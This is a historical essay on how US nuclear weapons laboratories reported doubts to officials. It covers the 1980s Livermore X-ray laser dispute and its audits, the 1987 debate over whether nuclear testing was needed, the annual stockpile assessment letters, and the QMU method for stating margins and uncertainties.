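Batzel suggested that Woodruff make his case in person. Woodruff spent about two hours with Nitze on 7 February and went through Teller's letter in detail. He never met McFarlane, and he didn't write to him because he assumed that Batzel would object to that as well. Teller's letters stayed in the files, where anyone with the right clearance could reread them or pass them on, but Woodruff left nothing in writing, so Nitze had only his memory of Woodruff's answer to one of them.

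His bluntest warning was in a draft that circulated in early February but stayed inside Livermore. He wrote that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept", although he also called it a very good idea. In the letter that went to the Department of Energy, he noted that the physics of Super-Excalibur might prove more difficult than that of the original.

### The brightness that might not have been there

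Livermore's next big test, code-named Cottage, took place in March 1985, and at first the results looked excellent. About two weeks later Teller ran into the journalist Robert Scheer at San Jose airport. Scheer recalled in a Los Angeles Times column, *Pssst. Want to Know a Secret?*, that Teller was "brimming with good news" about the test. On 23 April Wood briefed CIA director William Casey. He described a laser with many beams that could each aim at a different target, and said nuclear tests had already achieved a certain laser energy and efficiency.

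Those last two figures depended on an instrument that some scientists had begun to distrust. The Department of Energy later told Congress, in general terms, that the laser pulse was intense enough to interact strongly with the device measuring it. Public accounts add that part of the device could glow when heated, so some of the light it recorded might not have come from the laser. The scientists could not tell how bright the beam had been unless they measured that glow separately.

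George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, raised this possibility in a memo soon after the December 1983 test. In August 1984 Los Alamos scientists put an X-ray laser into one of their own nuclear tests, a check that only a rival design laboratory could make. They measured the laser by different methods and saw little or no sign of lasing. After Cottage they reviewed Livermore's results, used another of their own tests to check how the instrument behaved, and confirmed that the problem was real. An internal Livermore review agreed in June 1985, and JASON, the group of mostly academic advisers, examined the programme in September.

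Some later histories report that Los Alamos doubted whether Livermore had ever produced an X-ray laser. But GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), for which congressional auditors interviewed the critics, records that none of the people named in press reports of the dispute questioned that lasing had occurred. They disagreed about the laser's power. Physicists might find the laser's existence the more interesting question, but its power mattered for missile defence because a weak beam could not damage a missile.

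Livermore did revise its figures. Its staff had presented the Cottage results to the SDI office in June 1985, and according to GAO they presented the corrected data in another briefing in July. Unnamed officials had told the press that a July briefing used the old charts and left the problem out, and it is unclear from the unclassified record which account is right. Livermore also modified Wood's CIA briefing that summer. GAO does not report whether Casey saw the new version. Woodruff told the auditors that he could not get a meeting with Casey, though he did reach most of the other people who had received copies.

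Teller saw the president on 11 June 1985, before the July correction. That day Keyworth (1985), in *Memorandum From the Science Advisor to the President*, warned the White House chief of staff about "rather startling claims" by Wood. He predicted that Teller would claim a single device could destroy every Soviet missile, and noted that its feasibility was uncertain. The meeting lasted about a quarter of an hour, and no minutes have turned up. Reagan wrote in his diary that Teller had reported on missile defence research, and that the bad news was that Congress was cutting its funding. A sceptical adviser had again raised doubts, but nothing in the diary suggests that they had reached the president.

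The instrument problem became public that November. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Shadow Over ‘Star Wars’* complained that Livermore was going ahead with a $30 million test, code-named Goldstone, rather than waiting six months to a year for a new measuring device. Thirty members of Congress asked the Secretary of Defense to postpone the test. The Pentagon replied that there was "no reason to postpone", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*. Livermore altered some of its instruments and ran the test in December. By later accounts, the instruments showed a beam with at most a tenth of the predicted power.

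### Woodruff's resignation

Woodruff had resigned as associate director in October 1985. He explained why in a grievance he filed in April 1987 with the University of California, which ran Livermore. Someone leaked the grievance that October, and the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) quoted from it at length. Woodruff wrote that staying in the job had "lent my personal technical credibility" to what Teller and Wood were telling officials.

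Woodruff moved temporarily to a small intelligence unit at the laboratory, at his own suggestion. He alleged that Batzel then downgraded him to analyst, an entry-level post, and directed that he get no assignments that would give him "visibility". A university spokesman said Batzel's position was that Woodruff could say what he liked as a scientist, but only the director could speak for the laboratory. The university's inquiry attributed the affair to a valid difference of opinion between optimists and a more conservative manager.

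Soon after the leak, Woodruff met two members of Congress, the General Accounting Office opened an inquiry, and the university promised him a job of "suitable" status, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*. He left for Los Alamos in 1990.

The warning that finally got Congress's attention was thus a personnel complaint. It could circulate because it was about Woodruff's treatment and contained no weapon data. But without that data, the public could not judge who was right. When a reporter asked which information had been false, Woodruff replied that "you will never know", because it was legitimately classified.

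### Two audits

By then GAO had already audited the programme once for Congress. After the press reports of 1985, Representatives Edward Markey and Bill Green had sent the Department of Energy ten questions, and GAO checked the department's answers. Its staff read programme documents and interviewed managers, scientists and reviewers, mostly at Livermore. In June 1986 they reported that the X-ray laser was a research programme "with many unresolved issues". They agreed with the department that the measuring device had no "design flaw" as such, but could not explain why in an unclassified report. They accepted that some experimental data had been inaccurate. They also thought that Livermore now understood the uncertainties much better and had not needed to delay the Goldstone test.

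The department had also claimed to know of no major scientific concern that managers had failed to consider fully before a test. The auditors declined to give an opinion on this claim because it was so broad and their review was limited, but they added that they knew of nothing that would make them question its accuracy. A hurried reader could easily mistake that for an endorsement, though it meant only that a limited search had found no counterexample. The audit also did not examine what Teller had been writing to the White House.

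Representative George Brown asked for the 1988 audit, and Woodruff listed the statements he considered wrong. The auditors compared them with what Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had told the same officials, and found that the managers had made similar statements in most cases. Official presentations in 1982 and 1983, and a 1984 plan that staff from Los Alamos and Sandia helped to write, gave dates for reaching the Excalibur brightness that were consistent with Teller's, though they assumed budgets that the programme never received. Miller had used wording much like Wood's about the number of beams a few weeks before Wood briefed the CIA. The auditors also asked Livermore scientists who knew the programme whether the disputed statements were accurate, and the scientists did not generally agree.

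GAO openly stated that it was comparing two sets of claims. It took the managers' statements as the standard and did not try to determine whether anyone's information was correct. If Teller and the managers were both too optimistic, this method could not detect it. GAO also relied on documents wherever possible, which worked better for Teller's letters than for Woodruff's conversations.

The auditors' comparison was weakest for Teller's boldest claims. They found no official estimate of when Livermore would reach the Super-Excalibur brightness, which Teller had suggested was a few years away. They did not search the laboratory's records for anything like the desk-sized weapon because they considered it only a potential use of a theoretical concept. Yet Batzel had told a House committee in February 1986 that "there are no data" to support it. He later told the auditors that there were no data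 refuting it either, though most untested weapons lack such data.

In 1989 Representative Pete Stark demanded that the auditors retract the report, calling it inaccurate, misleading and biased, but they refused. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), they conceded that some of the Livermore scientists might since have changed their minds, but said they had verified that they "accurately reported what we were told at the time". That is a fair defence of the reporting, but Stark's supporters could still object that Congress had wanted to know whether officials had heard the truth, and had received only an accurate account of what people at Livermore were willing to say.

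### How far Teller and Wood were to blame

The auditors' evidence supports much of the defence of Teller and Wood. Teller's letters contained many qualifications, such as "in principle" and "potentially", and Batzel pointed out that nothing in them broke a law of physics. Wood's figures for energy and efficiency matched what the laboratory believed in April 1985, before it corrected the test results. Most of the scientists who gave GAO an opinion thought that reaching the Super-Excalibur brightness within a few years was conceivable or not impossible, especially with considerable support.

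The Department of Energy had also commissioned inquiries in 1987 from George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, and John Foster, a co-founder and former director of Livermore. Both found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had presented their views as their own. Foster reported that the officials concerned, including Keyworth, Nitze and McFarlane, did not feel misled and had heard similar talk from other advocates of visionary technology.

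Keyworth's memos support this in his case. The evidence is weaker for the others, since officials who had been misled about a secret experiment would not necessarily know it, and few people volunteer that they were misled. A letter's qualifications also help little if the reader can't tell how much weight to give them. The same weapon can be both "not impossible" and "very unlikely", and Nitze had only the hopeful version in writing.

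On this evidence, Teller and Wood probably did not invent results. They appear to have believed in the laser and described it at its most promising. Laboratories will always have people like that, and Teller's optimism about the Polaris warhead had turned out well. The laboratory's job was to make sure that officials also received, in writing, the less hopeful view of the manager who knew the programme best.

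### Finding the error and delivering the correction

Rival review found the technical error fairly quickly. Los Alamos had contrary measurements in 1984 and confirmed the instrument problem within months of Cottage. By the end of 1985 Livermore had revised its figures and altered its instruments. The National Academies committee later wrote that Los Alamos showed the concept to be infeasible, which is somewhat more than the audits support. An American Physical Society panel with access to classified work studied the whole field of beam weapons for 18 months and concluded in April 1987 that it would take at least another decade of research just to decide whether they were feasible. According to *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics* in The Scientist, the only technical challenge to the panel came from Wood and a physicist at Los Alamos, so opinion at the rival laboratory was also divided.

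Woodruff needed Batzel's consent to send his letters of correction to the people who had heard the claim, and Batzel ran the laboratory that stood to gain from it. In fiscal 1986 the SDI office was providing $20 million for the X-ray laser at Livermore, on top of the Department of Energy's own classified budget for it, and the Pentagon was proposing to transfer another $62 million, most of it also for Livermore. Batzel may have acted entirely from the motives he gave. But the arrangement favoured the optimists, even if nobody intended it to, because Teller and Wood could write to the White House as individuals, while Woodruff, as a manager, was speaking for the laboratory and needed permission.

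The critics at Los Alamos could not easily make up for this. They could challenge Livermore's measurements, but Teller had sent his letters privately to a few officials, and reviewers can't correct a claim they don't know exists. The 1986 auditors described the reviewers they interviewed as programme participants or peer reviewers rather than outside critics. These reviewers had reported problems to the programme's managers, who were considering them, but none of this gave Nitze a written objection.

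Dacey thought Batzel had the right to ask Woodruff not to put his views in writing, but admitted that in retrospect the record would have been more complete with them. At the university's request, Livermore planned to remedy the problem with a written policy distinguishing official views from its scientists' personal views. Under such a policy, Nitze would have known whose opinion he was reading, but he still would not have received a second one. About a week after the 1988 report came out, Energy Secretary John Herrington warned weapons scientists not to disagree in public, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

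By then the laser was losing its funding, after further tests had undermined Livermore's hopes of focusing the beam. Work on it as a weapon largely ended in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Test Is Quietly Canceled* (1992) reported that the laser's last scheduled nuclear test had been canceled that July, under a new policy that allowed nuclear tests only to improve the safety and reliability of weapons.

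## From 1987: signed yearly assessments in place of tests

In the spring of 1987, as Roy Woodruff was filing his grievance over the X-ray laser, Senator Edward Kennedy and five congressmen, including Edward Markey, asked Livermore for a second opinion on nuclear testing. They wanted to know whether past problems with warheads showed that the United States needed nuclear tests to keep its stockpile reliable. The alternative was to inspect old warheads, test them without a nuclear explosion, and rebuild them when they wore out. They asked for Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, by name. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, agreed to let Kidder do the study and see the relevant material. Batzel also had George Miller, who had taken over Woodruff's old job, write a separate report.

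Both reports are dated October 1987. Congress now had two opposing written judgements from people who had seen the secret evidence, something Paul Nitze had lacked on the X-ray laser.

### Two readings of the same failures

The reports barely differed on how many warhead types had had problems. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, found that 15 of the 41 types the two design laboratories had put into the stockpile since 1958 had needed further nuclear tests to find or fix a problem. They said that in three-quarters of these cases, only nuclear testing had revealed the problem. Kidder (1987), in *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons*, an abridged version of a classified study, reviewed 14 designs that supporters of testing often cited. According to Kidder's abstract, the history of these designs had "little if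 any relevance" to keeping the 1987 stockpile reliable.

Much of the list supports Kidder. In seven of the 15 types, radioactive decay in the ageing warhead weakened the explosion far more than the designers had expected. An aged B43 bomb gave half its predicted yield. But Miller and colleagues agreed that the laboratories had solved this problem long before 1987. Some other entries were not really failures of deployed weapons. The W79 artillery shell entered service with a known shortcoming, and the W80 cruise missile warhead failed its test just before deployment. One weapon appears only as "WXX" because the details were classified, so an outside reader cannot judge whether it belongs on the list.

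Miller's stronger evidence came from newer weapons. The W80 had passed non-nuclear tests at the lowest temperature it was supposed to withstand, but in a nuclear test at that temperature its primary gave only a small fraction of the expected yield. The W68, the warhead for the Poseidon submarine missile, had an explosive that was decomposing, so Livermore rebuilt it with a more stable one that designers had tried in an earlier nuclear test. The rebuilt warhead still fell short of the prediction. So did a W84 cruise missile warhead that had been in the field for a year. Livermore knew of small changes in how both had been made, but could not explain either shortfall. Miller and colleagues concluded that some production detail nobody had known to specify mattered. They doubted that anyone could copy an old warhead exactly, because suppliers close, batches of material vary, and workers fill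 gaps in the instructions from experience.

Kidder thought the existing warheads were robust enough to rebuild without a nuclear test, as long as the government made sure it could still get the materials. The W68 and W84 can be used to argue for or against this view. In both cases, experienced designers made a wrong prediction about a warhead they knew well. But the weapons were still good enough. The Navy kept the W68 in service with strict maintenance rules, and a further test of the W84 convinced Livermore that it was not close to failing.

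The tests had not been a regular check on old weapons either. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories fired about one stockpile weapon a year, calling this a stockpile confidence test. The National Academies pointed out in a 2002 study that nearly all of these weapons were newly produced, and that "production verification" would have been a better name. When a result differed from the prediction, the laboratories blamed the final design or the manufacturing, not age.

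### What the 1958 moratorium taught

The United States had stopped testing once before, from 1958 to 1961, and Miller and colleagues cited that moratorium as a warning. In 1959 two accidents with explosives killed six people at Los Alamos. The laboratory then switched the W52, a warhead for an Army missile, to a safer explosive. It could not test the new design, so it relied on calculations and non-nuclear experiments. Its scientists were confident enough in the design that they did not test it as soon as the moratorium ended. By the time they did, the warhead was already in the stockpile, and the test showed that its yield was too low to be of military use.

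The Polaris warhead, the W47, had a worse problem. Livermore had not made it "one-point safe", meaning that accidentally setting off the explosive at a single point would not cause a significant nuclear explosion. The moratorium prevented the tests needed for a safer design, so the laboratory added a mechanical safety device. The device corroded, and Livermore eventually found that a large fraction of the warheads would have been duds. Livermore had developed a third warhead, the W45, partly during the moratorium, and it needed five more tests after an aged W45 gave half its yield.

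Miller and colleagues also reported a significant loss of skilled people after three years without tests. They expected that under a new ban, designers' judgement would begin to fade in three to five years.

These episodes also fit a lesson closer to Kidder's, that a laboratory avoids most of the risk of such problems by sticking to tested designs. Los Alamos and Livermore had problems with the W52 and W47 because they had put something new into a warhead without testing it. Kidder recommended a "Readiness Program" to prepare for a ban, and he continued to favour rebuilding proven weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' list *Reports by Ray Kidder* includes a 1997 article in *Nature* in which he criticised the government's plans for doing without tests and again argued for rebuilding proven weapons. He did not oppose every test, and in 1991 he wrote two reports estimating how many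 it would take to give warheads better safety features.

Miller and colleagues also answered the argument that the troubled weapons had not been "thoroughly tested". They replied that no weapon ever is, because a typical design gets fewer than ten nuclear tests in its lifetime, too few to cover every temperature, age and manufacturing variation. This is a good reply, but it weakens their own case. If the tests had never covered most conditions, confidence in the stockpile had always depended heavily on judgement, and a test ban would take away less than it seemed to. They acknowledged that designers had fixed most stockpile problems without a new test, but they worried about what would happen once the people with test experience had retired.

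### The tests stop

Politicians ended testing before the designers had settled the argument. The last American nuclear test, Divider, took place on 23 September 1992. Six months earlier, Miller had told a House panel, in almost the same words as his 1987 report, that the country was "not ready today for significantly reduced nuclear test limits". After Divider, Congress imposed a nine-month pause, which President Clinton extended. In 1993 the government started the Stockpile Stewardship Program, meant to replace nuclear tests with computer simulation, non-nuclear experiments and closer inspection.

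In the summer of 1995 JASON studied whether the United States still needed to test. The physicist Sidney Drell led the study, and several experienced weapon designers took part, so it was partly peer review as well as expert review. JASON concluded that the government could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep. Some officials wanted a treaty that would allow small explosions, equivalent to perhaps 500 tons of TNT. JASON thought these would help maintain the stockpile only if they continued indefinitely, because a few years of tests could not check a part remanufactured later.

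On 11 August 1995, days after JASON reported, Clinton announced that the United States would negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests, subject to six conditions. Under the last, known as Safeguard F, he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy told him that they could no longer certify a weapon type they considered critical. This condition required regular checks, so in the same statement Clinton ordered a new yearly report and certification.

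The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate refused its consent in 1999, and the treaty never took effect for the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* recounts that the Senate debate was partly about whether the country could maintain its weapons without testing. The 1987 dispute was still going on at that time. The record of a 1997 Senate hearing, the U.S. Senate's *The Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*, reprints Miller's old report, which Livermore's director, Bruce Tarter, had submitted. But the moratorium and the yearly report both continued without the treaty, and Congress made the yearly report a legal requirement in the defence act for fiscal year 2003.

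For two decades, section 2525 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress*, required the yearly assessments. The defence act of December 2025 repealed that section and moved its provisions to section 6117 of Title 10, under the same heading. The laboratories' duties are the same in both.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) explains why officials stopped calling the yearly process certification. A laboratory director certifies a warhead once, when it first meets its military requirements, and the certification lasts until someone withdraws it or retires the weapon. Each year the directors judge whether the warhead still meets the standard it met when it was certified.

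### From a dismantled warhead to a signed letter

The evidence begins with surveillance, in which staff pick weapons at random from the active stockpile each year, take them apart, inspect them, and test them in a laboratory or in flight, without a nuclear explosion. If they find a problem that might affect safety or reliability, such as a manufacturing defect, a design mistake, or an effect of ageing, the laboratory can open a "significant finding investigation". Investigators look for the cause, work out how many weapons the problem affects and how seriously, and recommend a repair if one is needed.

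*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes the yearly process at Los Alamos, which begins in January when the NNSA sends the laboratory its instructions. Los Alamos and Sandia then jointly write a report on each type of warhead for which they are responsible. They draw on surveillance results, open investigations, recent experiments and simulations, and QMU, a method that compares a weapon's distance from failure with the uncertainty in that distance. Each report must also address whether the warhead needs a nuclear test. A draft goes out for comment in late April to outside reviewers, including Livermore and the military officers responsible for the weapon, and the final version appears in late July.

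These reports summarize existing work without adding new calculations or experiments, so a mistake in that work can pass into the report unless a reviewer goes back and finds it.

By law, each laboratory director must have at least one red team that includes experts from both of the other laboratories. The team must challenge the assessment and report its findings to the director. At Los Alamos, the director appoints the team in February. Its members read the drafts, question managers and staff, and deliver a written report in August. Livermore teams that have independently assessed the same warheads also brief the Los Alamos director that month.

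The director then writes a letter. The legal deadline is 1 December, but Los Alamos directors sign by the end of September. According to the laboratory, each letter takes nearly 14 months and more than 1,000 staff. Sandia's director writes about the non-nuclear parts. *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons' reliability* (2023), from Sandia National Laboratories, shows James Peery signing that year's letter in September.

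A fourth letter comes from the head of Strategic Command, which would use the weapons. The commander relies on an advisory panel made up mostly of people retired from the laboratories, the armed forces or defence companies. Each June the panel meets for about a week, and the laboratories and the services brief it on every weapon. The panel then tells the commander how confident it is in each type and where it disagrees with the laboratories.

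The letters go to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. The secretaries may add comments and conclusions, but they must send the letters to the President "without change" by 1 February. The President must forward everything to Congress by 15 March. If he doesn't, the directors and the commander must brief the congressional defence committees by 30 March.

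### What the law asks of the people who sign

Several of these rules would have helped in the X-ray laser affair, when Batzel kept Woodruff's corrections from reaching officials in writing. Today, a cabinet secretary who dislikes a director's letter can attach a rebuttal but cannot withhold or soften the letter, and a president cannot keep the signatories from Congress by doing nothing. Terry Wallace, then director of Los Alamos, stressed in *Developing the Annual Assessment* (2018) that nobody could change the specifics of his letter once the laboratory had issued it.

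This protection does not extend to people below the director, though. A designer who thinks a warhead is unsound can tell the red team but cannot write to the President. The red team reports to the director, who sends on a "concise summary" of its findings with his or her own discussion. If a law like this had covered proposed weapons in 1985, Batzel's opinion would have reached the White House intact, but Woodruff's would have arrived only if the red team had taken it up and Batzel had summarised it fairly.

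Each official signs for the weapons in his or her charge, so nobody can later blame a committee. The official must also state whether any underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve a problem and, if so, name the test in the letter and explain why nothing else would do. Officials must also identify tests that "might have value" without being necessary. Calling a test necessary could end the moratorium, and directors might avoid doing so for that reason alone. The second category lets them record a doubt with less political risk, but a nervous director could also use it for a test that is really needed.

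Signatories must also report anything that makes it harder for them to judge accurately. A director who has seen too few dismantled warheads to be sure of their condition is supposed to say so, rather than let readers assume the warheads are sound. In the mid-2000s the laboratories reported a surveillance backlog, caused partly by limits at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers take the weapons apart.

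The whole package must be "in classified form only". This lets directors describe a weakness in a warhead without revealing it to a foreign government or worrying about how a sentence will look in a newspaper. But Congress did not ask for even a short public version, so only cleared readers can compare what directors wrote with what they later said about it.

### The audit of 2007

Two members of the House Armed Services Committee asked GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, to describe the process. The auditors read the reports from the 2005 and 2006 cycles and interviewed people who wrote and used them. As in their X-ray laser audit, they did not check whether the assessments were correct.

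Laboratory officials said that the red teams had considerable freedom. Members could interview employees without telling managers first, and some were retired, which officials thought made them more independent. But the teams had no budget of their own and could not run experiments or collect data, so they had to rely on the laboratory to answer even their awkward questions. At Los Alamos, only the director and senior weapons managers saw the team's findings, while Livermore and Sandia shared theirs more widely with staff. Los Alamos's practice may have encouraged frankness, but the people who had done the work might never learn what was wrong with it.

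The package sent to the President in March 2006 is the best evidence in the audit that the letters were more than a formality. Its summary recorded that the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate, and that the directors and the head of Strategic Command disagreed about the long-term need for nuclear tests. The auditors did not say who took which side. NNSA and laboratory officials questioned whether the summary was worth the five months it took to prepare. The congressional staff and former White House official GAO interviewed found it useful for seeing how the conclusions changed from year to year.

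Clinton had linked the yearly report to the decision to resume testing, but according to the audit, the officials said they would not use it to raise an urgent problem. They would tell the secretaries, the President and Congress at once. They also said that before calling for a test, they would consider replacing a part, retiring some of the weapons, or accepting a warhead that no longer met all its requirements. A warhead could therefore have had a serious problem even if the letters called for no tests year after year.

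### What the public can learn

The public knew more about the early letters than it does about recent ones. In *The state of the nuclear stockpile* (2021), the Los Alamos director Thom Mason wrote that several letters from the 1990s were unclassified and only a few pages long. They dealt only with certification. Later letters covered new research tools, ageing, and programmes to extend the lives of warheads, but the public stopped seeing the letters as they became more informative. Mason quoted one sentence from his 2020 letter, about the pandemic: "Every Laboratory activity has been affected to some degree this year."

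Directors disclose the overall verdict. Wallace wrote in 2018 that the assessment let him conclude with confidence that the deterrent was reliable. Miller's *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) stated that the yearly assessments continued to find no technical need for a nuclear test. Readers without a clearance cannot see how close these judgements were or what objections a red team raised.

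In 1987 Miller feared that problems would go unnoticed without tests. The National Research Council's broader public study, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), reported "major successes" over the previous ten years in finding and resolving significant stockpile issues, along with notable problems in maintaining facilities and staff. So the laboratories can find at least some serious faults without nuclear explosions, but we can't tell from those faults how many others they have missed.

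### The call to resume testing

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests were system tests without a nuclear explosion, which the laboratories already carry out. Miller wrote in November that the moratorium was continuing. As of September 2026, the law still requires the directors and the commander to say each year whether an explosive test is necessary. GAO's officials estimated in 2007 that preparing one could take 18 months or more. At that pace, an explosive test ordered in October 2025 would not have taken place before the spring of 2027.

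In September 2025, *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing*, by the defence analyst Mark Schneider, argued that American weapons had become less reliable after more than 30 years without tests. Miller, who directed Livermore from 2006 until he retired in 2012, replied to it. He now disagreed with his own earlier warnings and concluded that nuclear testing "is not currently required" to maintain high confidence in the stockpile. Computers had become about ten million times more powerful, he wrote, and new experiments had let designers replace some adjustable numbers in their codes with measured physics. He also wrote that many of the problems in his 1987 report dated from the early development of modern weapons and were extremely unlikely to come up now.

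That is close to what Kidder had said about the same warheads in 1987. It suggests that the list of 15 was weaker evidence for permanent testing than Miller and his colleagues had thought. It doesn't show that Kidder was right about everything, because he preferred to rebuild proven weapons, while Miller credits three decades of investment in science, and nobody has tried Kidder's approach on its own. The forecast that Miller and his colleagues made about people is harder to judge. Miller finds today's designers more knowledgeable than those of the testing era, but says much of the evidence is classified.

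### Why a director might sign anyway

Schneider's most serious charge was about the letters themselves. Miller quotes him calling certification "a quasi-political exercise" and writing that "vested interests have developed at the labs."

A director has strong reasons to report that all is well. Admitting that a warhead might not work would alarm the armed forces and allies, and could suggest that the laboratory had spent billions on a programme that failed. It might also cost the laboratory money. Miller estimated that the 1985 testing budget would be about $1.6 billion in today's dollars, half of what the NNSA now spends on research, testing and engineering. He warned that a return to testing would "decimate" the existing programme. He was arguing against testing, but his warning also shows that a director who asked for a test would put that programme at risk.

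A director's interests do not always favour signing. Before 1992 the laboratories ran a large test programme and told Congress that they needed it. A director who wanted testing back, or who expected new money for it, could have raised doubts about a warhead. Still, it is uncomfortable that the laboratories defended tests while they had them and now defend the programme that replaced them. Miller's change of mind follows this pattern, but it may also be an honest response to better tools, and he would write the same report in either case.

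Miller answered Schneider from his experience as a director. He had received reviews from people at the rival laboratory who had done their own work on his warheads, and he found every step of the process "extremely intense". His testimony is valuable because few people have signed these letters, but he was also defending his own judgements.

The law makes it difficult to hide a disagreement between signatories, because each must write a separate letter that others cannot edit, and the letters reach Congress together. The disagreements recorded in the 2005 cycle show that this can work. It works less well for the most important question, whether a particular nuclear explosive package will explode as designed. Officials must assess only the weapons they are directly responsible for, so the letters on each package come from the director of the laboratory in charge of it and from a military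 commander who depends on advisers. The director of the other design laboratory, who is best placed to object, does not sign for it. That laboratory's criticism reaches Congress mainly as a summary in the responsible director's letter.

The process also offers little protection against an error that everyone shares. Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories, and asks whether the people judging the stockpile understand "what they know and what they don't know". He doubts that a few demonstration tests would help, because they would probably succeed and make people even more confident. He recommends that the government require an extensive outside review with access to all the classified data, and says the last one was in 1999. The panel he means was still reporting in 2003, when it wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee in *FY 2003 Report to Congress* (Agnew,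 Foster and colleagues, 2003). It was not very independent of the laboratories, since its chairman, John Foster, had once directed Livermore, and Harold Agnew had directed Los Alamos.

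## From 2001: margins, uncertainties and what their ratio means

While the United States was testing nuclear weapons, a senior designer's confidence in a warhead carried weight because the next test could prove it wrong. After testing ended in 1992, the laboratories lacked that check and had no agreed way of stating how sure they were or why. They did plenty of new science in the 1990s, but outsiders struggled to see how it related to any particular warhead. According to a JASON review, *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), many people thought of the research as a "giant sandbox". GAO reported that an advisory committee told the NNSA in 2002 that the laboratories' process for certifying weapons was ill defined and unevenly applied, and that this had led to major delays.

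By then Los Alamos and Livermore had begun work on a common method, quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis 2006), written in 2003 by two of the laboratories' senior managers, describes it. The two managers wanted "explicit and objective metrics" that each laboratory could use to review the other's weapons, and that would let the armed forces follow the reasoning behind a decision. The NNSA said that by 2005 the laboratories were using QMU in all the annual assessments.

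### From a spark plug to a ratio

A warhead explodes in a sequence of steps, and each step has to go well enough to set off the next. Eardley and colleagues compare this to a petrol engine, where a weak spark doesn't ignite the fuel, but once the spark is strong enough, extra energy makes almost no difference. Weapon scientists call the sudden drop in performance near the threshold a "cliff", and a step the weapon has to get through a "gate". One gate is the yield of the primary, which must be high enough to drive the second stage.

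Experts start by drawing up a watch list of the gates and of the ways the weapon could fail. For each item they choose a quantity that has to stay above a threshold, then estimate the threshold and the value the weapon will actually reach. The margin, M, is the difference between these two estimates. The uncertainty, U, is how far the estimates might be wrong in the unfavourable direction. They then compare the two:

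confidence ratio = M / U

The National Academies' *Overview*, the opening chapter of a study of QMU for Congress, gives an unclassified example. Suppose tests show that a detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and engineers design a firing system that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. M is 50 volts, U is 10 + 5 = 15 volts, and M/U is 3.3. Even if the firing system supplied only 140 volts, it would set off a detonator that needed 105.

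Engineers can get those figures by firing a lot of detonators. Los Alamos and Livermore can't do that with a nuclear explosive package, so they estimate U from simulations, old test data, smaller experiments and judgement. Two competent teams may estimate it differently.

In an invented example, some quantity has to reach at least 10, and two teams both estimate that it will reach 14, so M is 4. The first team puts U at 2, which gives a ratio of 2.0. The second team puts U at 3.5 because it distrusts a measurement of how one material behaves under pressure, and its ratio is about 1.1.

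The teams agree on the threshold and the best estimate. They disagree about U, particularly about one measurement, so a better experiment on that material might settle the argument. They may even agree on the verdict. Goodwin and Juzaitis require a ratio above 1, and the second team's figures meet that test because the lowest value it considers credible, 10.5, is still above the threshold. But Goodwin and Juzaitis also write that the margin must "significantly" exceed the uncertainty and, as GAO pointed out, they did not define the word, so someone still has to decide whether a ratio of 1.1 is enough.

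Now suppose a physical effect missing from both teams' simulations lowers the true value to 9. The weapon fails, but the ratios are still 2.0 and 1.1. Neither team could find the problem by estimating its known uncertainties more carefully, because the missing effect is not among them.

Designers can also try to improve the ratio by increasing the margin. In the invented example, a design change might raise the best estimate from 14 to 16. If nobody has tested anything like the new design, the first team might have to raise U from 2 to 5, and its ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.2 even though the margin had grown. For this reason, Eardley and colleagues warned the laboratories against studying margins and uncertainties separately.

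Their review also shows how easily the ratio can mislead someone who doesn't know the definitions. They define the margin as what is left after subtracting U, so the first team's 2.0 would become 1.0, and anything above zero would pass. They say that this is a convention and that others define M differently, which causes no trouble among people who know which convention they are using.

### Variation, ignorance and the experts themselves

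Uncertainty about a warhead can come from random variation, such as small differences between manufactured parts, or from limited knowledge, such as a poorly measured property of plutonium. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, another chapter of the same study, explains the difference with two imaginary sets of weapons, both of which an analyst might describe as "90 percent".

In one set, scientists understand the physics well, but the factory works to loose tolerances, and one weapon in ten will fail. In the other, the weapons are nearly identical, but scientists are unsure about a property of the material, so there is a 90 percent chance that every weapon works and a 10 percent chance that none does. A commander with the first set could use two weapons instead of one and have a 99 percent chance that at least one would work. With the second set, a second weapon would not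 help, because if the first failed, the other would fail for the same reason. The committee suggested reporting both how often scientists expect a weapon to work and how sure they are of that estimate, a practice borrowed from people who assess rare accidents.

Experiments can in principle reduce ignorance, and a factory can tighten its tolerances, but Eardley and colleagues raised the possibility that some of the variation is irreducible. In weather and other chaotic systems, tiny initial differences can grow into large ones, and the reviewers did not know how far this was true of nuclear weapons. They could not find out from the old tests, because the laboratories had never run a uniform series.

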